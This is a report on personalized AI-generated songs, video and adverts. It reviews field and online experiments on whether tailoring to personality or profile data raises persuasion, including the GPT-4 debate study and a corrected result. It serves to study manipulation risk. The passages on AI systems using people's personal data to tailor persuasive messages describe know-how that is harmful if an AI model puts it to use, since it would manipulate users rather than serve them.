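# Personalized AI-Generated Media: Emotional Influence and the Risk of Manipulation

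## What personalized generated media is and how its effects are measured

Personalized generated media is text, sound, images or video that an AI system produces for one person, using information about that person. The information can range from a first name to a diary. Songs are a familiar form, since anyone can now request one in a single sentence, but similar tools make portraits, short films and spoken messages.

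Winnie Anderson-Brown, a songwriter and singer, learnt a song at home as a child and never heard it anywhere else. Her mother told her that her father, who died in 1961, had written it. In January 2026 she entered the words into Suno, a service that turns written instructions into finished recordings, and it generated a sung version. In *The day AI made me cry*, a letter to a Jamaican newspaper, Anderson-Brown (2026) writes that it was as if he were singing from his grave, and that she could not hold back her tears. She had supplied only the words, so the arrangement and the voice were Suno's. Her coach had earlier used Suno to make her a motivational song after asking her some questions. It included her name and she calls the feeling indescribable, but it did not make her cry.

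A streaming service adapts music to its listeners by choosing among existing recordings, whereas Anderson-Brown's recording was made at her request. Nobody without her memories would hear in it what she heard.

Personalized songs predate AI music software. Songs of Love, an American charity, has made them for nearly thirty years. Michigan Public's *Songs of Love writes personalized music for kids* (2025) describes how a parent or carer fills in a form with a sick child's hobbies, pets, favourite foods and the names of relatives, and a musician writes a song from it. By 2025 the charity had made more than 46,000 songs, or about four a day. It then wanted to reach older people with memory loss, who grew up on big band, doo-wop and swing. Its founder, John Beltzer, concluded that he could never find enough songwriters able to write convincingly in those styles, so he turned to Suno. The form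 stayed the same, but each song needed less skilled labour, so more people could have one.

Some musicians think a personalized song matters because of the work someone put into it. Kenneth Aigen, who directs the music therapy programme at New York University, told the same reporters that a song with biographical details shows the listener that other human beings have seen and heard them. If he is right, listeners should respond more strongly to the same recording when they believe a person wrote it than when they know software did, which an experiment could test.

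### Degrees of tailoring, and what gets tailored

Personalization means adapting a message or work to its recipient, and it comes in degrees. At the first, everyone gets the same thing, such as a released single. At the second, a producer makes versions for groups, perhaps swing for listeners in their nineties and disco for their children. At the third, the system uses a profile of one individual. For example, *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes how Google's assistant Gemini draws on a user's linked Google apps, such as Photos, to generate images that reflect that user's interests and memories.

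The highest degree of personalization is the closed-loop system, which measures how a person responds and adjusts what it presents. For example, a music player could read the listener's pulse and slow the tempo until the pulse fell. *NoRe* (2025), which describes a research project that turns journal entries into music, comes close to this. It recommends letting people listen, refine the piece and listen again, so the feedback comes from the listener rather than a sensor.

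Personalized media varies in what is tailored as well as how finely. Some songs are tailored in content. *A musical time machine* (2026), from the charity Songs of Love, describes how Tobias, a boy in medical treatment, heard his name and favourite things in an anthem while his family sang along. Others are tailored in style, such as the charity's song for Joan, a 93-year-old woman with dementia, which used the sounds of her generation. Style can also be adapted to a listener's hearing. In *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), a study of songwriting with an AI music generator, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants could set their songs in pitch ranges and timbres they could perceive.

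Personalization can change the apparent speaker. *Son used AI to reincarnate his deceased father*, an episode of a consumer-technology podcast, covers a man who paid more than $150,000 to have his father's voicemails and journals turned into a talking hologram. Personalization can also change the timing. *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Gemini in cars uses the driver's connected apps to offer flight updates, directions to appointments and restaurant suggestions during the drive. A restaurant suggestion means more to a hungry driver than to the same person at a desk.

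How closely media is tailored to a person and which parts of it are tailored can vary independently. Joan's song was unique to her, but its style would have suited almost anyone her age. An experiment that rewrites a message for each reader but keeps the speaker and time of delivery the same tests only one kind of personalization.

### What the tools could make by late 2026

Suno released the sixth generation of its models in September 2026. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, the announcement by the company's chief executive, lists text, audio, images and video as possible starting points, and one sample request is for a song based on a picture, a recording and the user's journal entry. Two years earlier, this kind of work took several separate steps. For Emory ScholarBlogs' *A Song for Grandma (ft. suno, chatgpt, and mom)* (2024), a student gave ChatGPT her mother's writings about a grandmother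 who had died, had it write Chinese lyrics, entered those into Suno and edited the video by hand from old family photographs and clips.

The new models let a user change one word of a lyric and leave the rest of the song intact. This feature is smaller than the others but may matter more for personalization, because a company could perfect a single recording and then swap the name in it ten thousand times. Suno offers the lightest of the three models to everyone and says it screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorized use.

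Video has moved the same way. Gemini Omni, Google's video model, makes and edits clips from plain-language requests. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that users can build avatars of themselves for these videos from one selfie and a short voice recording. Google (2026) made the avatars free in its Vids editor on 17 November. It had announced the change at the start of the month but postponed it the next day without explanation, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*.

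In Google Vids, an avatar can only depict the account holder. The Gemini app has looser rules. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, adults can share an avatar with friends, family or collaborators, who can then use that person's face and voice in their own images and videos. Owners can later withdraw permission, but anything already made remains. Google does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In the Gemini app, then, a message can use a friend's face only if the friend has agreed, but Google's rules do not apply to other developers' software.

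The data has also become easier to get. A personal agent is an assistant with standing access to its user's accounts. Google's Personal Intelligence gives Gemini this kind of access to services the user has chosen to link, including Gmail, Photos and Maps. An ordinary inbox and photo library already contain the hobbies, relatives, pets and favourite foods that someone had to write down on the charity's form. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, interprets an October change to Google's privacy policy to mean that the company will use this material to target advertising when Personal Intelligence is on. Choosing an advert for someone is different from making one for them, but Google now has both the data and the generators.

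The French streaming service Deezer, which runs its own detector, has published figures on how many AI-generated tracks it receives, though these don't show how much of that music people hear. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) put the daily intake in April at around 75,000 tracks, up from 10,000 little more than a year before. In July, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported that AI-generated tracks had become the majority of new uploads for the first time. Writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

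These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams they drew in 2025 were fraudulent. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening to them would make up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer also lowers the number by keeping the tracks it detects out of its recommendations. More importantly, it can count only what people upload for the public. A song that a family makes for a grandmother and shares by phone never reaches Deezer, so its figures show a large volume of generic music but not how much personal music people make.

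The company also cites a survey that Ipsos ran for it in November 2025 with 9,000 people in eight countries. Given two AI songs and one human one, 97% could not tell which was which. If the test required labeling all three songs correctly, someone guessing at random on each would succeed one time in eight, well above the 3% who did. Listeners who called four songs in five human, whatever they heard, would succeed about 3% of the time. Comparing the result with chance therefore shows that it may owe as much to what people assume about music as to how good the imitations are.

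### How researchers measure the effects

Persuasion studies mainly measure clicks, purchases and stated opinions. Clicks and purchases are behaviors that an advertiser can count across millions of viewers, but they are rare, and a click can be accidental or reflect only curiosity. Studies of opinion more often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and report the shift in percentage points (pp). An average shift of 3 pp could mean that everyone moved a little, or that three people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other.

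Researchers usually measure emotion with ratings, and the wording matters because what a listener feels (felt emotion) can differ from what the listener thinks the music expresses (perceived emotion). A person can recognise that a song is sad while feeling nothing. Researchers also count chills, the goosebumps or shivers that come at moments of intense pleasure. Visible signs can be misread without a rating. Anderson-Brown says she cried for joy, but an observer who had only counted tears might have thought she was grieving.

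The same result can look large or tiny depending on whether it is reported as a relative or an absolute increase. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 buy a product after seeing an ordinary advert and 15 in 10,000 after seeing a tailored one. The relative increase is 50%, while the absolute increase is 0.05 percentage points, or five more buyers in every 10,000 people. Headlines tend to report the relative figure, but the absolute figure shows how little the average viewer was affected. A small absolute increase can still add up across a large audience, and over ten million people this one comes to 5,000 extra sales.

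None of these numbers has a clear meaning without a comparison. People who order a personal song probably already differ from people who do not, in how much they like music or how recently they lost someone. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which version, so the groups differ, on average, only in what they received. One group should be a control that gets no message or an unrelated one.

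Take an invented experiment on opinions. The control group ends at 50 on the scale, people who saw the best single message end at 58, and people who saw a message tailored to them end at 59. The tailored message has an effect of 9 pp. The gain from personalization, meaning the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the best single message shown to everyone, is

(59 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 1 pp.

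Nearly all of the persuasion came from receiving a good message at all. Although the control score cancels out of this calculation, the control group is still needed to tell whether the extra 1 percentage point came on top of a large effect or none.

Many studies instead compare a matched message, written for the recipient's trait, with a mismatched one, written for the opposite trait. If the mismatched message left people at 54, the matched one would lead by 5 pp. That is five times the gain just calculated, because the comparison is with a message that a campaign would have no reason to send to those people. If the mismatched group had ended at 48, part of the lead would have come from the mismatched message backfiring, which researchers could detect only by comparing the results with the control group.

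Studies of personalized music need similar controls. In a seven-day trial of the *NoRe* system, many participants described the music made from their journals as deeply personal. But they knew its source, so their descriptions cannot separate the effect of the journal from the pleasure of receiving new music or the effect of a week of writing. A stricter design would give some listeners music made from a stranger's journal. For songs that contain names, a control is easy to make by changing only the name and keeping the same recording and voice.

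### Two claims that need separate tests

Most discussion of personalized generated media includes the claims that persuasion and emotional response increase with the degree of personalization. A single comparison between a tailored version and a generic one cannot settle either claim, because most of the gain might come from replacing one version for everyone with versions for groups, and further tailoring might add very little.

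The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content. This finding compares AI and human authors, so it doesn't show whether tailoring content to a person makes it more persuasive.

Evidence that personalized media persuades people does not show that it affects their emotions, or vice versa. A driver who takes Gemini's suggestion of a restaurant has changed plans because the suggestion was useful, and was probably not moved by it. Strong feeling can also leave opinions unchanged or turn people against the sender, as when an advert mentions something the reader never meant to share. Feeling may make people readier to agree, but testing this requires a study that measures both emotion and persuasion in the same people.

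Winnie Anderson-Brown's letter shows how easily they can be confused. The song contained no request, yet she ends by comparing AI to a kitchen knife, dangerous but too useful to give up, and says that she will go on using it. We can't tell whether the song influenced that view, because she was already demonstrating Suno in her workshops before she typed in her father's words, and we don't know what she would have thought if she had never heard them sung.

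## Advertising matched to personality: the field studies

Advertisers have run the largest tests of whether people respond more to a message that fits them, because they can show an advert to millions of people and count clicks and purchases. The best-known test predates generative AI and used adverts made by professional designers and copywriters. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, described in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). They reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when the advert suited the viewer's personality. The two figures come from different campaigns, and their size depends a good deal on what the researchers compared the matched adverts with.

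### How a Like stood in for a personality

Facebook let advertisers target people by interest, using the bands, shows, hobbies and other things they had marked with a Like, but not by personality. To link interests to personality, Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. Its users took a standard personality questionnaire, saw their scores, and could let the app record their Likes. The researchers averaged the scores of everyone who had liked a given thing. People who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" were, on average, relatively introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" were relatively extraverted.

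For the largest campaign, the researchers kept only Likes with at least 400 followers in the data. They also dropped any Like whose followers were far from average on the four traits other than extraversion in the standard five-trait personality model, so that an introverted audience would not also be, for example, unusually anxious. They entered the remaining Likes with the most introverted and most extraverted followers into Facebook's advertising tool. The tool could combine interests only with "or", so an advert could go to anyone linked to just one of them.

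A single Like is weak evidence of someone's personality. The Likes that defined the introverted audience had an average extraversion score only 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the mean, while those that defined the extraverted audience averaged 0.54 above it. If scores within the introverted audience follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 42% of the "introverts" were more extraverted than average.

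The researchers argue that their results therefore understate the effect, since a full history of Likes would sort people more accurately. This is a fair point, because misclassification dilutes a real effect. But a Like also reflects things other than personality. Fans of a science-fiction series share tastes, and perhaps jobs and incomes, and an advert might suit them for those reasons.

A company can also use this method to infer people's personalities. If it advertised a link only to followers of a page that predicts introversion, everyone who clicked would unknowingly reveal that they were probably introverted. The company would not need any personal data beforehand.

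### Three campaigns and their absolute numbers

The largest campaign sold beauty products for a British online retailer to women aged 18 to 40 and ran for seven days. Designers made five adverts for extraverts and five for introverts, and a panel of 38 women confirmed that the two sets differed as intended. The researchers showed each set to both an extraverted and an introverted audience, which gave four groups. Of the 3.13 million women the campaign reached, 390 bought something.

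| Audience | Purchases after adverts written for introverts | Purchases after adverts written for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 121 of 762,197 (15.9 per 100,000) | 62 of 762,218 (8.1 per 100,000) |
| Extraverted | 90 of 791,270 (11.4 per 100,000) | 117 of 814,308 (14.4 per 100,000) |

Together, the matched groups made 238 purchases among about 1.58 million people, and the mismatched groups made 152 among about 1.55 million. The rates are 15.1 and 9.8 per 100,000, so matched adverts sold 1.54 times as well, which is where the headline figure of 50% comes from. The difference is about five purchases for every 100,000 people reached.

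Five in 100,000 was still worthwhile for the retailer because adverts cost so little to show. It spent a little over £1,900 on each half of the campaign, or about an eighth of a penny per person. The matched adverts returned around 410% of spending, compared with 300% and 219% for the two mismatched groups.

The gain from personalization is smaller. The best single advert, the introverted one, sold about 13.6 per 100,000 across both audiences, which leaves a gain of

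15.1 − 13.6 = 1.5 purchases per 100,000 people reached,

which is less than a third of the difference between matched and mismatched adverts. All of it comes from the extraverts, who bought at a rate of 14.4 per 100,000 after their own adverts and 11.4 after the introverted ones. If the two sets of adverts worked equally well on extraverts, chance alone would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In fairness to matching, the retailer could not have known beforehand which advert would win, although a small trial would have given it a good idea.

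A second campaign, for a crossword app, used openness to experience, a trait that runs from conventional to curious and unconventional. It reached 84,176 Americans and led to 500 installs. People who saw a matched advert clicked 1.38 times as often as people who saw a mismatched one, and installed the app 1.31 times as often. The install rates were 0.66% for matched adverts and 0.51% for mismatched ones, a difference of about 15 installs per 10,000 people.

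The whole advantage of matching came from the conventional audience, of whom 0.96% installed the app after the traditional advert and 0.41% after the unconventional one. Open people were also slightly more likely to install it after the traditional advert (0.54% against 0.48%), though that gap could be chance. Showing everyone the traditional advert would have brought in at least as many installs as matching did, so this campaign is not evidence of a gain from personalization.

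The third campaign advertised a bubble-shooting game to the company's existing audience, women aged 35 and over who followed similar games. The researchers checked those games against the myPersonality data and found that this audience leaned towards introversion. They then tested the company's usual text, which promised "intense action", against a gentler one that asked whether the reader had had a hard day and suggested a puzzle to wind down with. The install rate was 0.37% with the gentler text and 0.32% with the usual one, a difference of 50 installs per 100,000 people.

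This is the only one of the three campaigns that compared tailored wording with an advert the business was actually using, so it is the most relevant to practice. But the test included no extraverted audience, so the gentler text may simply have been better written. Matz and colleagues report a supplementary check for this and conclude that the text's general appeal does not explain the whole effect.

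### The missing effect on clicks

Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science, and his colleagues re-examined the clicks in the beauty campaign and raised two main objections, according to a University of South Australia (2018) press release. Click rates were slightly below the industry average for Facebook, and the adverts with the highest click rate were designed for extraverts, but introverts opened them more often.

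The campaign's figures support this objection. Introverts clicked on the extraverted adverts at a rate of 0.36%, the highest of the four groups, and on the introverted ones at 0.35%. Overall, matched and mismatched adverts both had a click rate of 0.33%. Matz and colleagues had already reported that matching made no difference to clicks in this campaign, so the objection corrects a loose reading of their abstract more than it corrects the paper. Low click rates overall also have no bearing on whether one advert outsells another.

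Because matching did not affect clicks, any effect on sales must have arisen after people reached the retailer's website. About 4.6% of those who clicked on a matched advert went on to buy, against 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. A matched advert may put people in a frame of mind to buy, or a mismatched one may attract people who are curious about the picture but have little interest in the product. The people who clicked in the two conditions may also have been different kinds of shopper from the start.

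### How Facebook chose who saw each advert

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised that last possibility in a published letter about the study. The researchers had described an audience to Facebook, and Facebook's software had then picked which members would see each advert, so people were not randomly assigned to adverts.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chooses which advert to show. Each time a user is about to see an advert, the adverts aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner depends on how much the advertiser will pay and on a machine-learning prediction of how relevant the advert is, including how likely the user is to click or buy. The prediction depends on the advert's content, so two adverts with identical settings can go to different people, which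 researchers call divergent delivery.

Divergent delivery can even reverse a result. Suppose advert A sells to 30 in 100,000 keen shoppers and 6 in 100,000 other people, while advert B sells to 25 and 5. A does better with both groups. But if the software sends A to an audience that is 20% keen shoppers and B to one that is 60%, A sells to 10.8 people per 100,000 and B to 17. An experimenter who saw only these totals would pick the worse advert. Braun and Schwartz (2024) show that targeting can distort the size and direction of results in this way.

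In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues conceded that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain this pattern. The two-by-two design partly supports this. If the software had merely found better customers for one set of adverts, that set would have sold better to both audiences. To produce the pattern in the table, the software would have had to find better customers for the introverted adverts among introverts and for the extraverted adverts among extraverts.

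Advertising software is designed to find the people most likely to respond to a particular advert. If some introverts like quiet adverts much more than others do, the software can seek them out. The matching effect would then be real for the people who saw the adverts but larger than it would be for introverts in general. So divergent delivery seems more likely to have inflated the result than to have created it entirely, though the published numbers cannot rule out either.

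Matz and colleagues also checked that their results held after controlling for age, but later work shows why such a check is not enough. Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Facebook's owner, Meta, and hold its stock, examined 181,890 of the company's A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more campaigns. They compared the campaigns' audiences on age, gender and similar features, and on 72 numbers that Meta's systems use to summarize each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

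They also examined 3,204 Lift tests, which compare people eligible to see an advert with a randomly chosen group from whom Meta withholds it. Only 0.16% of those comparisons passed the same threshold. A Lift test avoids the problem because the software runs the same selection for both groups and replaces the control group's advert at the last moment.

Gordon, who had signed the letter criticizing the 2017 study, co-wrote this work. He and his co-authors defend divergent delivery as a deliberate feature, since an advertiser wants to know how a campaign will do under normal conditions, including the effects of the software. To test whether the wording itself persuaded people, they recommend giving every version the same objective, targeting, budget, bidding and placement. They found only 20 tests set up that strictly, and none showed a sign of imbalance.

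Another approach measures the software's contribution directly. In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) ran a campaign on Meta with three versions of an advert. One group got an ordinary advert, and another got one with a fragment of text aimed at women. A third group got an advert that looked the same as the ordinary one, but Meta's software read the information from the advert aimed at women.

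Changing only the hidden information raised the share of women in the audience by 2.07 percentage points. Changing the visible text as well lowered it by 0.68 points, for a net rise of 1.39. About three-quarters of the total movement, counting both directions, came from the software. The experiment measured who saw the advert, so it can't show whether women found the text more persuasive. It does show that someone running an ordinary two-version test would have credited the visible wording with a shift that the software produced.

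### Personalized AI video on WhatsApp

A company that messages its customers directly can avoid the auction. In a study published in *Frontiers*, Kapoor and Kumar (2025) worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products and randomly assigned its customers to one of three WhatsApp adverts. Over 21,000 people took part, according to Zaino's account of the research, *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy).

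Some customers received a video in which an AI-generated avatar spoke a script tailored to what they had bought before. Others received an image with text, the usual format for marketing on WhatsApp, also tailored to their purchases. The rest received a generic video. The personalized video's click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalized image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's.

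These effects are far larger than any in the Facebook campaigns. A gain of 6.5 percentage points is 650 extra clicks for every 10,000 people. The different settings would account for much of the gap, since the WhatsApp recipients already knew the shop and got its messages in the same place as messages from their friends. Clicks are also much easier to get than purchases.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to the personalized generated media this report covers, but its design can't fully separate the effect of the medium from the effect of personalization. The trial varied both but lacked the fourth group needed for a full test, a generic image, so it can't show whether tailoring helps images as much as it helps videos. Subtracting one gap from the other shows that the generic video beat the personalized image by about 2.9 points, so any gain in clicks from tailoring the image was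 smaller than the gain from switching to video.

The effect of AI is even harder to isolate, because no customer received a personalized video filmed by people. A human presenter reading the same script might have done better or worse. AI certainly lowered the cost, since most shops could not afford to film a separate video for each purchase history. The retailer's marketing staff kept full control of the message and used AI only to produce it.

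Part of the gain may also have come from choosing a more relevant product to talk about. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Clicks fell sharply when the extension replaced Facebook's targeted adverts with untargeted ones. The adverts had not been rewritten for anyone, so the benefit of targeting came entirely from selection. A video that mentions a customer's last purchase combines selection with tailored wording.

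Each customer received a single message, and Kapoor and Kumar note that people may have clicked because a talking avatar was new to them. If so, the advantage should shrink as such videos become common. Sending several messages over a few months could have tested this.

### AI-written adverts on Meta

In 2026 El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, combined the two strands by running AI-written adverts through Meta's delivery system. They asked the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 8B to write adverts for Guardian articles, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The adverts used three kinds of tailoring. Linguistic tailoring changed the tone, for example to informal language for the young. Conceptual tailoring added themes absent from the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. Contextual tailoring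 picked out the parts of the article most likely to interest the group.

The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the best adverts for a single article, then ran them in the United Kingdom alongside a generic text and an image with no text. They measured engagement by counting likes, shares, comments and saves. None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall. Linguistic tailoring significantly lowered it among older adults, 14% of whom engaged with the linguistically tailored advert, compared with 19% for the generic text.

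The null result is weaker than it looks because each advert reached only about 500 to 800 people. A difference between two adverts had to be around five percentage points before it was unlikely to be due to chance, so the study could not have detected gains as small as those in the 2017 campaigns. Some of the raw figures also lean towards personalization. Among women, 27% engaged with the linguistically tailored advert and 21% with the generic one, though 26% engaged with the image with no text.

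All three models also date from 2024 and are far behind the best systems of late 2026, and one was small even then. Newer models might write better tailored adverts, but they would also write better generic ones, and the gain from personalization depends on the gap between the two.

The researchers then surveyed 800 people from the same four groups, and the answers were a poor guide to behaviour. Women most often picked the generic advert as the most appealing of the four with text (41.8%), but in the live test it had the lowest engagement of any advert shown to women. Older adults most often said that people like them would prefer the linguistically tailored advert, but it was the only advert that significantly lowered engagement in their group. These results should make us cautious about studies that measure persuasion by asking people which message they find convincing.

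In a separate experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues removed all targeting instructions and let Meta's software decide who would see each advert. An image with no text went to an audience that was 62.7% male. Adding text with a tone tailored to women lowered the male share to 54.4%. Contextual tailoring for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%.

The same approach backfired with older people. They made up 14% of the audience when the advert used only the image, but about 8% when the researchers added linguistic or conceptual tailoring meant for them. The researchers suggest that the software did not associate the article with older users, and that the extra cues narrowed the audience further. Wording alone changed who saw the advert, the mechanism Eckles, Gordon and Johnson had warned about.

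Meta's software usually delivered engagement at a lower cost for the best tailored advert in each group than for the generic text. Among young adults, for example, each engagement cost €0.10 with the linguistically tailored advert and €0.13 with the generic one. Advertisers would therefore have a financial reason to keep tailoring messages even if readers were no more persuaded by them.

### Persuasion, emotion and the measurements nobody took

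Field studies have an advantage as evidence of persuasion because the people in them spent their own money or installed something on their own phones, and were not trying to please a researcher. However, none of the Facebook campaigns included a group that saw no advert, and some of the 390 buyers might have bought from the retailer anyway.

The mismatched adverts may also have put off women who would otherwise have bought something. Introverts who saw the extraverted adverts had the lowest purchase rate in the beauty campaign, 8.1 per 100,000. A Lift test of each advert, run separately on each audience, would show whether the mismatched adverts reduced purchases.

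The decisions were also small ones, about cosmetics and puzzle games. Matz and colleagues chose consumer products because these raised few ethical problems. They warn that someone could use the same method to aim casino adverts at people whose personalities are associated with problem gambling, but they did not test this. The results don't show whether people resist more when the stakes are higher, or are easier to influence when an advert touches a compulsion. None of the campaigns measured opinions, which researchers have studied mainly in online experiments, including tests of matched messages written by AI.

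The studies tell us even less about emotion, because none of them included questions about what people felt. The text with the question about a hard day appeals to tiredness and the wish for relief, but someone might have installed the game because they like puzzles. A customer who clicked on the avatar personalized with their purchase history may have been charmed, curious or uneasy. A like on an advert comes closest to an emotional response, but people also like adverts out of habit or to be seen doing so.

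Matz and colleagues expected emotion to matter, and suggested that mood might show when a person is easiest to persuade. They noted that people in a good mood rely more on quick impressions and judge products more kindly, and that software can estimate mood from speech, video or phone sensors. To test this in the field, a researcher would need to know each person's mood before the advert appeared, send the matched advert at a randomly chosen moment, and ask a sample of viewers how it made them feel. Meta already surveys users about brands after showing them adverts, so the last step would only require changing the question.

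## Experiments on personalized arguments and conversations

Online experiments are less realistic than advertising campaigns but give researchers more control. Researchers recruit people, usually through a paid survey site, and collect a profile of each one, such as a personality questionnaire or a few facts about age, gender and politics. They then randomly assign each person to see either a message tailored to their profile or something else. Participants rate the message, or rate their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compare the groups. Because advertising software doesn't pick the audience, these experiments avoid the imbalances that affected the 2017 Facebook campaigns.

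To measure the gain from personalization, an experiment has to compare personalized messages with the best generic message. Many experiments, like the Facebook campaigns, instead compare matched messages with mismatched ones. Often they show people two adverts side by side and ask which is more persuasive. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 (the introverted advert) to 11 (the extraverted one), with 6 meaning no preference, and introverts average 7 while extraverts average 9. The researchers would report a matching effect, because extraverts prefer the extraverted advert more strongly than introverts do. But both groups prefer it, so a company would lose nothing by showing it to everyone.

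### Messages written for one personality trait

In 2024 the lead researcher of the Facebook campaigns and colleagues published seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote the messages. The instructions were short, such as a request for an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Six of the experiments compared messages written for different traits or moral values. In the first, with 120 people, a rise of one standard deviation in extraversion was associated with a shift of 0.40 standard deviations towards the extraverted advert. In a repeat with 471 people, the shift was 0.29. Neither experiment found a matching effect for adverts written for agreeable people. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no detectable difference. Across all seven experiments, 20 of 33 matching effects were statistically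 significant.

The effects were weaker when people were asked about money. In one experiment, 320 people each saw one phone advert and one political speech. They rated the matched versions as more effective but weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more.

The seventh experiment was the only one that compared personalized messages with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, tailored to the most distinctive trait of each of 297 people. Each person also saw a generic advert for each product, drawn at random from five. Counting only the first advert each person saw, those shown the tailored Rome advert said they would spend $117 more on the trip, on a scale that went up to $2,000, with a plausible range of about $5 to $230. For the trainers, the difference could have been due to chance. The Rome figure probably overstates the gain from personalization,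 because nobody had to pay anything and a random generic advert is easier to beat than the best of the five.

Also in 2024, Almog Simchon and two co-authors tested political adverts that ChatGPT had tailored to openness, and the tailored adverts did better. Later papers disagree about what those adverts were compared with. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, say they were compared with mismatched versions. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, say they were compared with non-personalized adverts, and add that the individual effects were small. Only a comparison with non-personalized adverts would be evidence that tailoring improves on a generic advert.

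Xu and colleagues ran three experiments in China with 618 people after exclusions, nearly all of them graduates. In the first, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. Matching the message to the trait had an effect in only one combination of trait and topic. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them by about 0.7 standard deviations more than other people did. The researchers also found unintended differences in content between paired messages. The smartwatch advert for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does, while the one for people low in openness mentioned payments and health data.

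In the second experiment, every version had to mention the same features, so only the style varied. Effects of matching then appeared in nearly every combination, at 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the third experiment, which used five new topics, 16 of 18 tests were significant.

Participants overall also preferred certain styles for certain topics, which Xu and colleagues call topic stereotypes. The extraverted advert for a music festival beat the introverted one by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, a larger gap than almost any matching effect in the study. For disaster relief, a warm, agreeable appeal worked better. A festival organizer who knew nothing about the audience could therefore do well by sending everyone the extraverted advert. How much tailoring would add is unknown because none of the three experiments included a generic message.

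### Relevance as an explanation

*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalized adverts generally had more effect than generic ones on people's attitudes and stated intentions.

They also tested two possible explanations. Perceived relevance is the sense that a message concerns oneself. Perceived intrusiveness is the sense that the advertiser has gone too far into one's private life, which might be expected to cancel out the benefit. Relevance explained the persuasive effect and intrusiveness did not, though people may still have been uncomfortable with the use of their data.

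The result fits the fall in clicks when researchers replaced Facebook's targeted adverts with untargeted ones. But the evidence for relevance comes from people's own ratings, and people who like an advert for other reasons may well rate it as relevant too.

### GPT-4 in a debate

In a conversation, unlike in an advert, an AI can tailor its argument to what the person has just said. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. They randomly assigned which side each person argued, whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, and whether the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before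 and after the debate.

GPT-4 with a profile was the most persuasive opponent. People who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without a profile. In pairs of debates where one of these two opponents was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. The same profile did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

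The 81.2% figure combines two differences, since the winning opponent was an AI and also had a profile of the person it debated. Comparing GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one isolates the effect of personalization, and the paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected value is P = 0.07, and the increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a plausible range from −2.9% to +127.6%. Converted in the same way as before, GPT-4 with a profile would win about 60% of unequal pairs, with a range from 49% to 69%. This range is compatible with no gain and with a very large one. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people.

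GPT-4's texts also had much the same length, tone and analytical style whether or not it had a profile. However, the researchers had limited it to one or two sentences per stage, which left little room for tailoring.

### The largest test

In a 2024 study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts used survey answers to tailor AI-written messages of about 200 words on privacy, sanctions, NATO and renewable energy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports that tailoring had mixed additional gains over generic messages, which were already persuasive.

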